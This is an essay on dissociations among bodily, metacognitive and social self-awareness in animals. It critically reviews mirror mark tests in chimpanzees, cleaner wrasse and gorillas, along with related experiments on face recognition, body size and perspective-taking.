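# Dissociations among bodily, metacognitive and social self-awareness across species

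## The kinds of self-awareness and what a dissociation is

Self-awareness is awareness of one's own body, of one's own thoughts and feelings, or of one's place among other individuals. Psychologists have looked for it in animals mainly with mirrors since Gordon Gallup reported in 1970 that chimpanzees can recognise their own reflections. Later researchers also tested whether an animal can tell when it is unsure of an answer, whether it takes into account the size or weight of its own body, and whether it understands what another animal can see.

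Some monkeys skip questions that they would probably get wrong but never recognize themselves in a mirror, while some animals pass the mirror test but show little other evidence of self-awareness. Psychologists call such a mismatch between test results a dissociation. It may mean that self-awareness is several capacities that can exist separately, or only that some tests are harder than others or suit some animals badly.

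### Bodily, metacognitive and social self-awareness

In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes four types of self-awareness and argues that treating them as a single phenomenon is a mistake.

Bodily self-awareness is awareness of one's body as distinct from other things and as under one's control. DeGrazia's example is an infant playing with her foot. When she grabs a plastic block, she feels something only in her hand, but when she grabs her foot, she feels something in both hand and foot, and she can repeat the feeling at will. From many such episodes she learns that her hands and feet are parts of her. DeGrazia calls this "bodily agential self-awareness" and includes in it the sense of where one's limbs are, sensations such as pain and hunger, a sense of where one is and of lasting through time, and an awareness that one can act.

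An animal could feed itself without self-awareness. DeGrazia imagines a creature that moves towards food when it needs it and pulls away from harm, each by a fixed response, with no overall model of itself in a wider world. Frogs may be close to this. In a 1973 experiment, a surgically rewired frog snapped at prey with left and right reversed but still steered correctly round obstacles. DeGrazia takes this as some evidence that frogs have no unified awareness of themselves acting in the world, though he notes that it is only one experiment. A split in an animal's vision also need not mean a split in its sense of its own limbs. DeGrazia (2009) had suggested in *Self-awareness in animals* that most or all sentient animals have bodily self-awareness. In the later chapter, he is confident that reptiles, birds and mammals have it but leaves the question open for insects.

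Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive states. A woman uses it when she notices that she is unsure of a telephone number and looks it up before dialling. DeGrazia's nearest term is "introspective awareness", which is awareness of one's own mental states, including feelings. He distinguishes having a state from being aware of having it, since a newborn may feel pain without being aware that she feels it. Metacognition is broader in one way, because an animal might act on its own doubt without being aware of doubting. Researchers mostly test animals for uncertainty monitoring, in which the subject declines, bets on or seeks help with the trials it is likely to get wrong.

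Social self-awareness is awareness of oneself as one individual among others, including how one stands to them or appears to them. A chimpanzee may, for example, give way to a stronger male, remember that the two of them have groomed each other, and join in on his side in a fight. DeGrazia thinks such behaviour is best explained by the animal having some grasp of its own position. He cites Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth's work on vervet monkeys, which know who is related to whom and who outranks whom. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would give, because a monkey could learn whom to avoid without representing its own rank.

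Social self-awareness is also different from mental-state attribution, or theory of mind, which means treating another individual as seeing, knowing, wanting or believing something. Thinking about someone else's mind does not by itself amount to awareness of oneself. DeGrazia, however, classes mental-state attribution as metacognition because it also involves thoughts about mental states.

DeGrazia's remaining type is narrative identity, a sense of one's life as something like a story, with detailed memories, values, relationships and plans. Children seem to acquire it at three or four. He considers it the type most likely to be unique to humans, though he leaves the question open for great apes, whales and dolphins.

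He thinks the types are connected. He argues that an animal aware of itself as the subject of bodily feelings will ordinarily be aware of having those feelings when they occur. If so, bodily self-awareness would nearly always come with some introspection, and introspection would extend as far as reptiles. The argument seems to skip a step, because an animal could have a model of its body, and also be in pain, without ever representing the pain as a state it is in.

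### The mark test

*Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) describes in detail an experiment that Gallup had published in 1970. He kept several wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees for ten days, each in a small cage in an otherwise empty room with a full-length mirror. At first the chimpanzees treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, bobbing at it, calling to it and threatening it. After the second or third day this behaviour began to give way to self-directed behaviour, the use of a mirror to inspect or handle parts of the body that the animal cannot see directly. The chimpanzees groomed those parts, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces.

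Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognised their own reflections, but he worried that other people would not trust his impressions, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with bright red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin some days before and found that it had no smell or feel. After the chimpanzee woke in its cage, he counted how often it touched the painted spots, first without the mirror and then with it.

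Touches to the marks increased more than twenty-five-fold. The chimpanzees also looked at their reflections for much longer than in the preceding days, and sometimes examined or sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye. As a control, Gallup marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and behaved as though they had met a stranger, which implies that the other chimpanzees had learned to recognise themselves during the ten days. Macaques in the same study showed no sign of self-recognition.

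Chimpanzees touch their faces anyway, so the mark test depends on comparing the number of touches with and without the mirror. In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes challenged this comparison. She proposed that the animals were still drowsy during the count without the mirror, and touched their faces more later because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, point out that most researchers wait until the anaesthetic has worn off, sometimes for more than a day, and that some have obtained passes without using any. In 1997 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues found that chimpanzees touched the marks as soon as the mirror appeared and then quickly lost interest, and that they touched the marked brow and ear far more than the unmarked ones. An animal that was merely waking up would do neither, so the drowsiness explanation looks wrong. But Heyes (1996),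 in *Self-recognition in primates*, still questioned whether the mark test is a valid measure of self-recognition, and whether a self-concept explains self-recognition at all.

A subject passes the mark test if it uses the mirror to touch, inspect or remove the mark. However, an animal could pass without recognising itself. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle points out in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that it might mistake its reflection for a marked stranger and check its own face in case it has a mark too. Researchers therefore also look for self-directed behaviour, although an animal can apparently meet one criterion without the other.

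A failure can also be a false negative, because an animal might recognise itself but not care about a spot of dye. In 1980, Gallup and others introduced the partial safeguard of also putting dye on the wrist or belly, where the animal can see it without a mirror. If the animal investigates that mark but ignores the one on its face, indifference to dye does not explain the failure.

In 1972, the psychologist Beulah Amsterdam published a version for infants, in which she put rouge on children's noses. *Wild recognition*, a 2025 study of baboons, credits Amsterdam and Gallup with inventing the test independently. Some children pass at about 18 months and most by age two.

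Mirror self-recognition is treating one's reflection as an image of oneself. It is a performance, like finding the exit of a maze, rather than a further kind of self-awareness alongside the bodily, metacognitive and social kinds. Few researchers doubt that chimpanzees can do it, but they disagree about what it requires of them, and so about which kind of self-awareness passing a mirror test shows.

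### Three accounts of how an animal passes

Gallup himself attributes mirror self-recognition to a self-concept. Because the observer and the thing observed in a mirror are the same individual, he argues, an animal must already have an identity of its own to infer whose image it is. On this account, a chimpanzee has a self-concept before it encounters a mirror. Boyle reports that Gallup later described this self-concept as a sense of identity, psychological continuity and personal agency. Gallup also holds that an animal with such a concept can use its own experience to infer what goes on in other minds.

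If the mirror only reveals an existing self-concept, anything that stunts the self-concept should also impair self-recognition in the mirror. Gallup adopted the idea of the sociologist Charles Cooley and the philosopher George Herbert Mead that people come to conceive of themselves by seeing themselves as others do. He and his colleagues therefore compared wild-born chimpanzees with chimpanzees raised in isolation in a laboratory. On the mark test, the wild-born animals touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones. The team then took three more isolated chimpanzees, none of which recognised itself, and housed two of them together for three months. Afterwards those two showed preliminary signs of self-recognition, but the third, which had stayed alone, did not.

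These results fit the account, though Gallup conceded that they fit others too. Isolation may damage learning in general, and a chimpanzee that has never met another chimpanzee has no reason to find it odd that a companion only ever copies it. Boyle raises the more basic difficulty that nothing in the mirror task singles out the animal's psychological properties. A chimpanzee has to use its eyes and its sense of movement without having to think about them, and the red spot on its ear is a fact about its body.

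The psychologist Robert Mitchell therefore proposes a less demanding account, in which an animal needs two abilities. It must understand that mirror images correspond to things outside the mirror, which many monkeys understand well enough to find hidden food. It must also be capable of kinaesthetic-visual matching, which means matching the felt movement of its body to the movement it sees in the mirror. Mitchell suggests that the sense of movement gives the animal a rough, moving picture of its own outline. On this account, a chimpanzee that raises an arm feels the arm go up, has some idea of how that would look from outside, and sees a figure in the mirror do the same thing at the same moment. Because it knows that reflections resemble and move with the things they reflect, it can infer that the figure is an image of its own body.

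Thomas Suddendorf and David Butler defend a third account, which rests on secondary representation. A primary representation is a model of the present situation, while a secondary representation is one the animal can hold apart from present reality, such as a model of a past or hypothetical situation. An animal that can hold both at once can compare how it expects to look with the figure in the mirror and recognize that both are of the same animal. It notices the mark because the mark doesn't match its expectation.

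Suddendorf and Butler think the expectation can come from looking at oneself, whereas Mitchell requires it to come from felt movement. A study of infants gives their view some support. The infants did worse at recognising themselves when experimenters had secretly changed their clothes, and much better once they had had a chance to see what they were wearing. In *The nature of visual self-recognition*, Suddendorf and Butler (2013) conclude that self-recognition is a by-product of a general capacity to collate representations, and need not be a sign of any other aspect of self-awareness.

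Mitchell's account and the secondary-representation account both make self-recognition depend on knowing what one's body looks like, which is a form of bodily self-awareness. Boyle agrees that this knowledge is necessary but doubts that it is enough. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies, and they can use mirrors to find things and even to guide their hands, so they seem to have everything they need for the inference. She thinks they lack the capacity for the thought "that's me". She compares them to Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows a trail of footprints round a thicket without realising that they are his own. He could inspect the tracks closely and still not realise this.

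Boyle calls the missing capacity objective self-awareness, which means thinking of oneself as one object among others in the world. It is neither bodily nor psychological in itself, because one can identify oneself with something on either kind of evidence. Boyle's account identifies very well what the other two accounts leave out. It does less to explain why a monkey cannot think of itself this way, beyond suggesting that the thought is difficult.

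If Gallup is right, a species that recognises itself in a mirror should also have a fairly rich conception of its own mind. Finding a species that recognises itself but plainly lacks such a conception would count against his account, but would be unsurprising if Suddendorf and Butler are right.

### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is success on a test of one capacity together with failure on a test of another. The idea comes from the study of brain injury. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, find the principle already in the French physician Bouillaud, in 1825. The standard definition is much later. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, takes it from a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, whose example concerned telling things apart by touch and by sight:

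| | Discrimination by touch | Discrimination by sight |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | normal | impaired |
| Patient B | impaired | normal |

Patient A alone shows a single dissociation. Patients A and B together show a double dissociation: two opposite dissociations, one patient having the first ability without the second and the other having the second without the first. (Teuber also required the two injuries to be in different places, a condition that cognitive psychologists have since dropped.)

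A single dissociation, such as the loss of sight while another capacity is spared, is weak evidence for separate capacities, because sight may just be more easily damaged. Teuber was thinking of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Destroying more than about 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze could survive the loss of half the cortex. This difference doesn't show that rats have separate faculties for simple and complex mazes.

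Suppose that two tests depend on a single capacity, and that passing takes 40 units of it on one test and 60 on the other. A subject with 50 units passes the easier test and fails the harder one, which is a single dissociation. No subject can do the reverse, because anyone with enough units to pass the harder test also has enough to pass the easier one. A double dissociation requires both patterns, so it cannot occur when the tests depend on one capacity and the pass marks are fixed.

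When scores are graded, damage to a single mental resource can produce the crossed profiles of a double dissociation. Bates and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients, one who has lost 25 per cent of the resource and one who has lost 70 per cent. Performance on the first task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the second holds up until about 30 per cent of the resource has gone, then collapses. The patient with the smaller loss therefore does better on the second task than on the first, while the other patient shows the reverse pattern. Davies accordingly treats the step from a double dissociation to separate mental components as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn.

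The inference is even harder to make from species than from patients, partly because the same test can be harder for one species than another. A test with a mirror and a spot of dye may be easy for an animal with hands and sharp eyes, and very hard for one that relies on smell. Davies also notes that researchers who study patients assume that all healthy people share one mental architecture, from which an injury takes something away. Researchers can't make that assumption about a chimpanzee and a fish. Even if the tests were fair to both species, opposite results would show only that evolution can produce either capacity without the other. The two capacities might still depend on each other in an animal that has both.

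### Convergence and clusters

How researchers interpret a mismatch between tests of self-awareness depends partly on what they think self-awareness is. The convergence assumption is that valid tests of self-awareness should agree because they measure one capacity. Researchers who accept it will see a mismatch as a sign that at least one test is flawed or that one of the results is a false negative.

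On the cluster view, self-awareness is a set of capacities that tend to occur together, though none requires all the others. If this is right, we should expect an animal that does well on one test to do well on others more often than not, with some exceptions even when every test is sound.

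## Mirror tests on a fish, the cleaner wrasse

The cleaner wrasse is a small coral-reef fish that feeds mainly on parasites it picks off larger fish, called clients. In 2019 a team led by Masanori Kohda in Osaka reported that cleaner wrasses had passed the mark test. If these fish recognise themselves but have no rich conception of their own minds, they are a counterexample to Gallup's account of self-recognition. Researchers still dispute whether the fish recognise themselves, and have studied their other abilities much less.

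### The 2019 experiment

Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, put ten wild-caught cleaner wrasses in separate tanks, each with a mirror along one wall. Seven of the fish attacked their reflections at first, but the attacks had stopped by the seventh day. Around the third to fifth days, the same seven began to make odd, very brief movements, such as dashing along the glass or swimming upside down, about 36 times an hour, and each fish favoured one or two of them. None of the fish made these movements without the mirror, or when facing another cleaner wrasse through glass. The team suggested that the fish were checking whether the figure in the mirror moved when they did.

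The team could not paint a mark on the fish, which live in water and are coated in mucus, so they anaesthetised each one at night and injected a coloured gel just under the skin. The gel made a brown spot of one millimetre by two, about the size and colour of a parasite. Fish have no hands, but many scrape themselves on rocks or sand to get rid of parasites, so the team counted scrapes. They marked four fish on the throat and four on the head, but counted only the throat scrapes because the fish sometimes scraped their heads anyway.

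The team watched the throat-marked fish under four conditions: no mark with the mirror visible, a transparent mark with the mirror visible, a brown mark with the mirror covered, and a brown mark with the mirror visible. Three of the four fish scraped their throats, 37 times in total, and only when they had a brown mark and could see the mirror. The fish did not react to brown spots on the mirror, so seeing something like a parasite is not enough to make a cleaner wrasse scrape.

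However, the fish that scraped most, 16 times, was one of three that had shown little aggression and few of the odd movements, and that the authors had counted as failing the earlier part of the test. Either a fish can come to recognise itself without testing the mirror in this way, or the odd movements are not tests.

The researchers argued that if scraping counts as a pass for a dolphin, it should count for a fish, but they did not conclude that the fish were self-aware. They thought it enough to suppose that the fish took the reflected body to be their own. They also conceded that the fish might have felt the mark as well as seen it.

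### Is scraping a sign of self-recognition?

In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal questioned both the scraping as evidence of self-recognition and the use of an injected mark. Chimpanzees inspect themselves in a mirror in many ways, whereas the fish made a single stereotyped movement that many fish make without a mirror. The injection was probably painful or irritating. The transparent mark showed that this feeling alone did not cause scraping, but he argued that the feeling and the sight of a spot together might. Similarly, rhesus macaques that ignore a purely visual mark will use a mirror to groom around an implant in their heads. He concluded that the fish were closer to monkeys than to apes.

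Gallup doubted that the fish recognized themselves in the mirror. He told National Geographic that a fish might be scraping its throat to draw the attention of "the other fish" to a parasite, and in Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* he said that cleaner wrasses are hardwired to be preoccupied with parasite-like spots. In *Self-Recognition in Animals*, Gallup and Anderson (2020) conclude that only humans and some great apes have shown clear and reproducible self-recognition.

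Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, designed a set of experiments to answer these critics. The results for throat scraping were:

| Mark and what the fish could see | Fish that scraped |
|---|---|
| Brown mark, familiar mirror | 14 of 14 |
| Brown mark, mirror covered | 0 of 14 |
| Blue or green mark, familiar mirror | 0 of 6 |
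| Brown mark, another marked fish behind glass | 0 of 6 |
| Brown mark, first sight of a mirror | 5 of 9 |

There is evidence against Gallup's suggestion that a cleaner wrasse scrapes itself to tell another fish about a parasite. If that were the reason, a wrasse should scrape when its neighbour has a brown spot on its throat, but none of the six fish tested did so in two hours.

The blue and green marks are a good reply to de Waal. The same six fish received blue, green and brown marks by the same method, and all six scraped the brown one. A visible spot together with whatever the fish felt from the injection was therefore not enough. The spot had to look like a parasite. (This also means that a team who had happened to choose blue would have reported that the species fails.)

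The researchers injected the brown mark about three millimetres deep in six more fish, instead of less than one. These fish scraped about 2.5 times an hour without a mirror and 2.75 times with one. Fish in discomfort evidently scrape whether or not they can see themselves, so the normal, shallow mark probably does not hurt or itch. None of these experiments rules out the possibility that the shallow mark causes a faint sensation that matters only when the fish sees its reflection.

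In another experiment, the researchers moved six fish that were used to mirrors to a new tank, and later moved the mirror within that tank. The fish did not attack their reflections in either place. Gallup and James Anderson had proposed this check because two macaques that had grown used to a mirror began to threaten it again when someone moved it. The researchers admit, though, that a fish might stay calm because it has got used to one particular "other fish" and recognises it wherever it appears.

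De Waal's objection that the behaviour is narrow still has some force. The marked fish did spend about three times as long in an upright position that would show them their throats, but nobody has seen a cleaner wrasse do anything as varied as a chimpanzee does with a mirror. Kohda and colleagues reply that fish are not generally curious or playful and cannot touch most of their own bodies. That seems a fair explanation, but nearly all the evidence from mirrors is still one kind of response to one kind of mark.

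### Recognising a photograph

The dispute then moved on to what kind of self-awareness the fish might have. The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes public self-awareness, attention to things about oneself that others can perceive, such as appearance and behaviour, from private self-awareness, attention to things they cannot perceive, such as emotions, goals and memories. Morin holds that kinaesthetic-visual matching could explain success in front of a mirror. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) explain in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that this matching would involve only public self-awareness, since anyone can see an animal's movements.

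A photograph does not move, so an animal cannot recognise itself in one by matching movements. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, therefore showed ten fish life-sized photographs through the glass of their tanks. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After they had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test, the authors showed them four kinds of picture, two of which combined the face of one fish with the body of another:

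| Photograph | Mean attacks in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 20.2 |

The fish clearly relied on the face. The authors infer from this that the fish compare the photograph with a mental image of their own face. Because the authors consider a mental image to be a mental state, they conclude that the fish have private self-awareness.

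The photograph tests show that a fish can respond to its own face without matching any movements at that moment. Matching may still play a part in self-recognition, because the fish left their own photographs alone only after days with a mirror. The study's proposed explanation is that a fish first learns from its movements that the reflection is its own, and then memorises the face. Mitchell's account could also allow this.

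It is less clear whether the fish knew the face was its own. Many fish can tell their neighbours apart by their faces. A cleaner wrasse that had seen the same harmless fish in the mirror for a week might learn that fish's face and stop attacking it, without recognising it as its own. Face learning alone could therefore explain the drop in attacks.

The researchers tried to rule out this explanation with eight other fish. Territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays in its place but attack it if it leaves and returns. The researchers let each fish get used to a neighbour behind glass, hid the neighbour for a day, and then showed the fish a photograph of the neighbour's face on a stranger's body. They did the same with the fish's own face after covering the mirror for a day. On average, the fish attacked the neighbour's face 9.1 times, a stranger's face 17.5 times and their own face 1.5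 times.

But the fish had lived with mirrors for months and beside that neighbour for only four days, so the two familiar faces were not equally familiar. The paper argues that a rival that has left and returned should provoke attacks however well the fish knows it. That may be true, but a neighbour of several months would have been a much better comparison.

Their last experiment is harder to explain away. They took eight fish that had spent a week with a mirror but had never been marked, and showed each one a photograph of itself with a brown spot added to the throat. Six of the eight scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a photograph of a familiar fish with a spot. Learning that a certain face belongs to a harmless fish would not lead a cleaner wrasse to scrape its own throat when a parasite appears below that face. The fish must also connect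 the face with its own body.

This experiment also addresses de Waal's worry about the injection, because these fish had nothing under their skin to feel. But the numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once in an hour. Each fish also always saw the marked photograph of itself before the unmarked one. However, cleaner wrasses hardly ever scrape their throats without a reason, so even a single scrape is informative.

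Recognising one's own face, in the sense of acting on what one sees there, thus requires both a learned image and a link between that image and one's own body. The link could be the thought "that's me" that Boyle describes, or something much narrower that the fish uses only for dealing with parasites. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The inference to private self-awareness looks wrong in either case. A fish's face is part of its appearance, which Morin classes as public. The fish may need a mental state to remember its face, but it doesn't have to be aware of that state. A cleaner wrasse that remembers its neighbour's face also has a mental image, but nobody would call that awareness of its own mind.

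Morin (2023) raises related objections in *Self-awareness in fish?*, a letter to the journal. He points out that the researchers measured scraping and a lack of attacks, and only assumed that a mental image lay behind them. Even if the fish has such an image, he writes, it would be one tiny aspect of private self-awareness and would not show whether the fish has access to its emotions, goals or thoughts. Even that seems to overstate the result, because the photograph tests support only a kind of bodily self-awareness, in which the fish knows what its own face looks like.

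### Judging its own size

In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) tested whether cleaner wrasse know their own size, which matters to them because larger fish usually win fights. They showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10 per cent larger than the viewer, the same size, or 10 per cent smaller. At first the fish threatened all three sizes alike. Eight of them then spent a week with a mirror and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. When shown new photographs, the eight fish threatened the larger and same-sized strangers for less time than the smaller ones. The seven fish without a mirror were as aggressive as before.

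A partition kept the fish from seeing the mirror and the photograph together, and the authors measured the first threat, before the fish had left the photograph. They infer that the fish had an accurate mental image of their own size, but the statistical support is less clear than this suggests. The overall analysis showed that the mirror group became less aggressive while the other group did not, but it did not show that the change depended on the size of the photograph. The difference between sizes appears when the mirror group's second session is analysed alone.

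The design also leaves open a simpler explanation. Each fish in the mirror group had met an opponent of exactly its own size that matched every attack and never gave way. It might have learned not to pick fights with fish of that size or larger, without recognising the opponent as itself. A third group that spent the week opposite a live rival of the same size would have tested this, but the study had no such group.

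In preliminary trials, fish that had never seen a mirror threatened photographs 10 per cent larger than themselves but not photographs 20 per cent larger. So they could already roughly compare their own size with a rival's, and the mirror may have improved a sense of their bodies that they had before.

### The first sight of a mirror

Five of the nine fish that saw a mirror for the first time in the 2022 experiments scraped their throats within two hours. This was awkward because Gallup and Anderson's criteria imply that an animal new to mirrors should not pass straight away. Kohda and colleagues had expected these fish to scrape less often, and the fish did, but the researchers conceded that the result could be used as evidence either for or against self-recognition.

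In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish the night before uncovering a mirror for the first time. Seven fish attacked the reflection. All nine then spent a period leaning towards the mirror, lining themselves up with it and gazing at it. Six fish scraped their throats within two hours, the quickest after about half an hour, and all six did so only after the attacks and the gazing had stopped.

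The researchers take this to mean that the fish recognise themselves much sooner than previously thought. They now think that the fish that swam upside down and dashed about in earlier experiments already recognised themselves and were exploring the mirror. On the third and fourth days, three fish picked up bits of shrimp, carried them upwards, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, touching the glass as they went. The researchers think these fish were finding out how the mirror works. The behaviour is striking, but three fish are limited evidence for this interpretation.

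The group once treated this result as ambiguous but now counts it as evidence for its view. That may be right, since the order of events fits self-recognition quite well. A fish that scraped merely because it saw a parasite on a stranger would have no reason to wait until it had stopped fighting and gazing. But to exclude a reaction to a marked stranger, researchers would still have to show one to fish that had never seen a mirror. The fish that ignored a marked neighbour in 2022 had long experience of mirrors and had known the neighbour for several days.

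Sogawa and colleagues also conclude that the fish must have been self-aware before they saw the mirror, because learning could not work so fast. But an animal can easily learn something in half an hour, so the speed rules out only slow learning. It is still plausible that the fish already had some sense of their own bodies, because a fish has to feel its movements to match them to a reflection.

### One group's evidence

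In the 2025 review, Kohda's group counted 37 of 38 cleaner wrasses as passing the mark test when given a brown mark and a large mirror. The count evidently leaves out fish that were new to mirrors. Few species have such a high pass rate. But all the mirror and photograph experiments on this fish come from Kohda's laboratory in Osaka and its collaborators, and no independent laboratory seems to have published a repeat of the mark test.

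To help make up for this, the group had new students carry out the main 2022 replication without the members of the 2019 team, and had observers who did not know the condition score 5 of the 16 videos in the photograph mark test. However, Kohda himself checked the students' 2022 counts of throat scraping. Gallup and Anderson ask for positive results from different laboratories. Research on magpies shows why this matters, since two of five passed a mark test in 2008, but Soler and colleagues found no evidence of self-recognition when they repeated the experiment in 2020.

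The fish probably connect the reflection with their own bodies. Each rival explanation accounts for some of the experiments, but none explains both why the fish scrape themselves after seeing a marked photograph of themselves and why they don't after seeing a marked neighbour. One successful replication outside Osaka would strengthen the case much more than another experiment there would.

### What else the cleaner wrasse can do

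The cleaner wrasse would be a clear case of mirror self-recognition without other kinds of self-awareness only if it failed good tests of those other kinds. The best evidence about its social abilities, from a different team, suggests that it may have some understanding of what others see.

Male and female cleaner wrasses often serve a client together. They eat its parasites but prefer its mucus, and if either fish cheats by biting the mucus, the client tends to leave. When the female cheats, the male often chases and bites her. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, tested whether females cheat more when the male cannot see them. They gave each of 12 females a plate with 12 pieces of flake food and 2 pieces of prawn, which cleaner wrasses prefer. They took the plate away as soon as she ate prawn, and then let the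 male out.

Females ate an average of 4.5 pieces of flake before cheating when the male was behind a transparent partition, and 3.6 when he was behind an opaque one. The difference was greater for females whose partners punished them more. The effect is small, and the paper acknowledges an obvious alternative explanation. An opaque partition also hides the male from the female, so she may simply eat more flake before cheating when she can see him.

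A second experiment, with 11 pairs, avoided this problem by letting the female choose between a plate behind an opaque barrier and one behind a transparent barrier. If she understood what the male could see, she should have preferred the opaque barrier when he was watching and had no preference when he was already out of sight. In the first 12 trials, females chose the opaque barrier more often when the male was visible. In the next 12, the pattern reversed. Males were more likely to punish females who had fed behind the opaque barrier, whether or not the males had been able to see, so the females may have learned that hiding did not help them avoid punishment. That would explain the reversal, but the evidence for mental-state attribution would still come mainly from the first 12 trials.

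These experiments concern what a partner can see, so they don't show that the fish understands beliefs. Sensitivity to a partner's view is also not the same as social self-awareness. Other behavior hints at social self-awareness, since cleaner wrasses live in hierarchies based on size and treat a client better when other potential clients are watching. But a fish could do this by learning which situations bring food, without any idea of its own rank or reputation.

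There is even less evidence of metacognition. Kobayashi and colleagues noticed that fish with mirror experience swam back and forth between the photograph of a stranger and the mirror, and suggested that they might be checking their size because they were unsure of it. But a fish should be least sure how it compares with a stranger of its own size, and these fish went to the mirror most when the stranger was larger. The threat from a larger fish explains this better than uncertainty does. Kobayashi and colleagues left metacognition to further research, and the group's 2025 review cites some evidence of perspective-taking and of a basic memory for past events, but no test of metacognition in the species.

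Tests of whether cleaner wrasses understand what others see have given mixed results, and apparently no one has properly tested whether they know when they are unsure. Such a test seems feasible because cleaner wrasses already choose between plates of food in experiments. Researchers could make the two plates hard to tell apart, add a third with a small but certain reward, and see whether the fish choose the third on the trials they would otherwise get wrong.

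## Gorillas, chimpanzees and differences within a species

Kohda's group reports that nearly every cleaner wrasse passes the mark test, a much higher rate than in great apes. In most studies fewer than half of the chimpanzees clearly recognise themselves, and gorillas, their close relatives, rarely do. Gorillas have hands and good eyesight, so the test should suit them about as well as it suits chimpanzees. If gorillas know their own bodies well, their failure would be a dissociation that an unfair test can't easily explain.

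### Gorillas in front of mirrors

Murray, Anderson and Gallup (2022), in *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, review 21 studies and use one of them, Suarez and Gallup's *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (1981), as the standard for judging the others. Suarez and Gallup gave four gorillas, aged 13 to 19, a mirror for five hours a day over 16 days. The gorillas gradually stopped treating the reflection as another gorilla, but they never used it to inspect themselves. The researchers then anaesthetised them and marked their faces, and also their wrists to check whether they were simply indifferent to marks. The gorillas took an interest in the wrist marks but did not touch the face marks. The wrist marks are an imperfect control because touching a wrist takes less effort than touching a face. Chimpanzees and orangutans passed in the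 same study.

The best-known exception is Koko, a gorilla who grew up among people and learned signs from the psychologist Francine Patterson. Patterson and Ronald Cohn reported that Koko groomed herself at a mirror from the age of three and a half, put on make-up in front of it and photographed her reflection. She also passed a mark test. But these accounts are anecdotal. Patterson marked Koko without anaesthetic, and Heyes objected in 1995 that Koko could have felt the marking, or touched the spot by chance and then seen pigment on her fingers. According to Murray and colleagues, Patterson has refused Gallup's requests to examine the videotapes.

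In 2007 Posada and Colell reported that Xebo, a 17-year-old male gorilla who had spent 28 hours with a mirror, passed the mark test. After his keeper marked him, he spent half an hour without the mirror. He immediately wiped off the control marks, which he could see directly, but did not touch the mark on his face. Once the mirror was present, he touched the facial mark and smelled his fingers, first away from the mirror and then in front of it. This is better evidence than Koko's because the researchers watched him without a mirror first. But he was away from the mirror when he first touched the mark, so he may have found it by accident.

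An accident certainly helped Otto, a 45-year-old male in a 2008 study. He put a water bottle to his face and got paint on it, and only then touched the mark at the mirror.

Eight of the 15 mark-test studies in the review report that a gorilla touched its mark. Murray and colleagues scored each study's methods and found that methods had improved over the years, but that better methods were not correlated with more evidence of self-recognition. The two highest-scoring studies both had negative results. Murray and colleagues conclude that gorillas in general show no compelling evidence of self-recognition. The negative results in those two studies support this more strongly than the lack of correlation, which is weak evidence because many of the studies had only one or two gorillas and four used the same pair.

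### Two tests at one zoo

*Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2025) tested more gorillas than any of those 21 studies. Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues gave a mirror task and a test of body awareness to 11 gorillas and 15 chimpanzees at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands.

In the mirror task, the researchers scattered small hand mirrors around each enclosure, one per ape, for two weeks. For a week before and a week after, they put out transparent pieces of plastic of the same shape. The gorillas handled the objects for about 12 hours in total and the chimpanzees for about 82 minutes. The researchers saw 27 cases of an ape touching or grooming itself while looking at a mirror. A chimpanzee named Erika did this 22 times and another, Tushi, four times. One gorilla did it once, but so briefly that the researchers did not count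 it as self-recognition. Erika had an abscess on her nose at the time and used the mirror while trying to drain it, so she had a reason to look that the other apes lacked.

The second task tested whether the apes understood that their own weight could hold a box shut. The box had food inside and a lid on top, which fell closed unless an ape held it open. After training, the researchers placed the box on the ground, then hung it from ropes, then mounted it on a pole. When the box was on the pole, an ape had to climb onto it to reach the lid, then step off the lid to lift it.

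Both species did this very well. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98.3 per cent of their attempts to open the box on the pole, and gorillas in 96.7 per cent. The apes made slightly more mistakes there than in the other positions, but the species did not differ. When the box hung from ropes, they also sat on it less than on a control box with open holes, which they could empty from on top, so they seem to have kept off the lid in advance.

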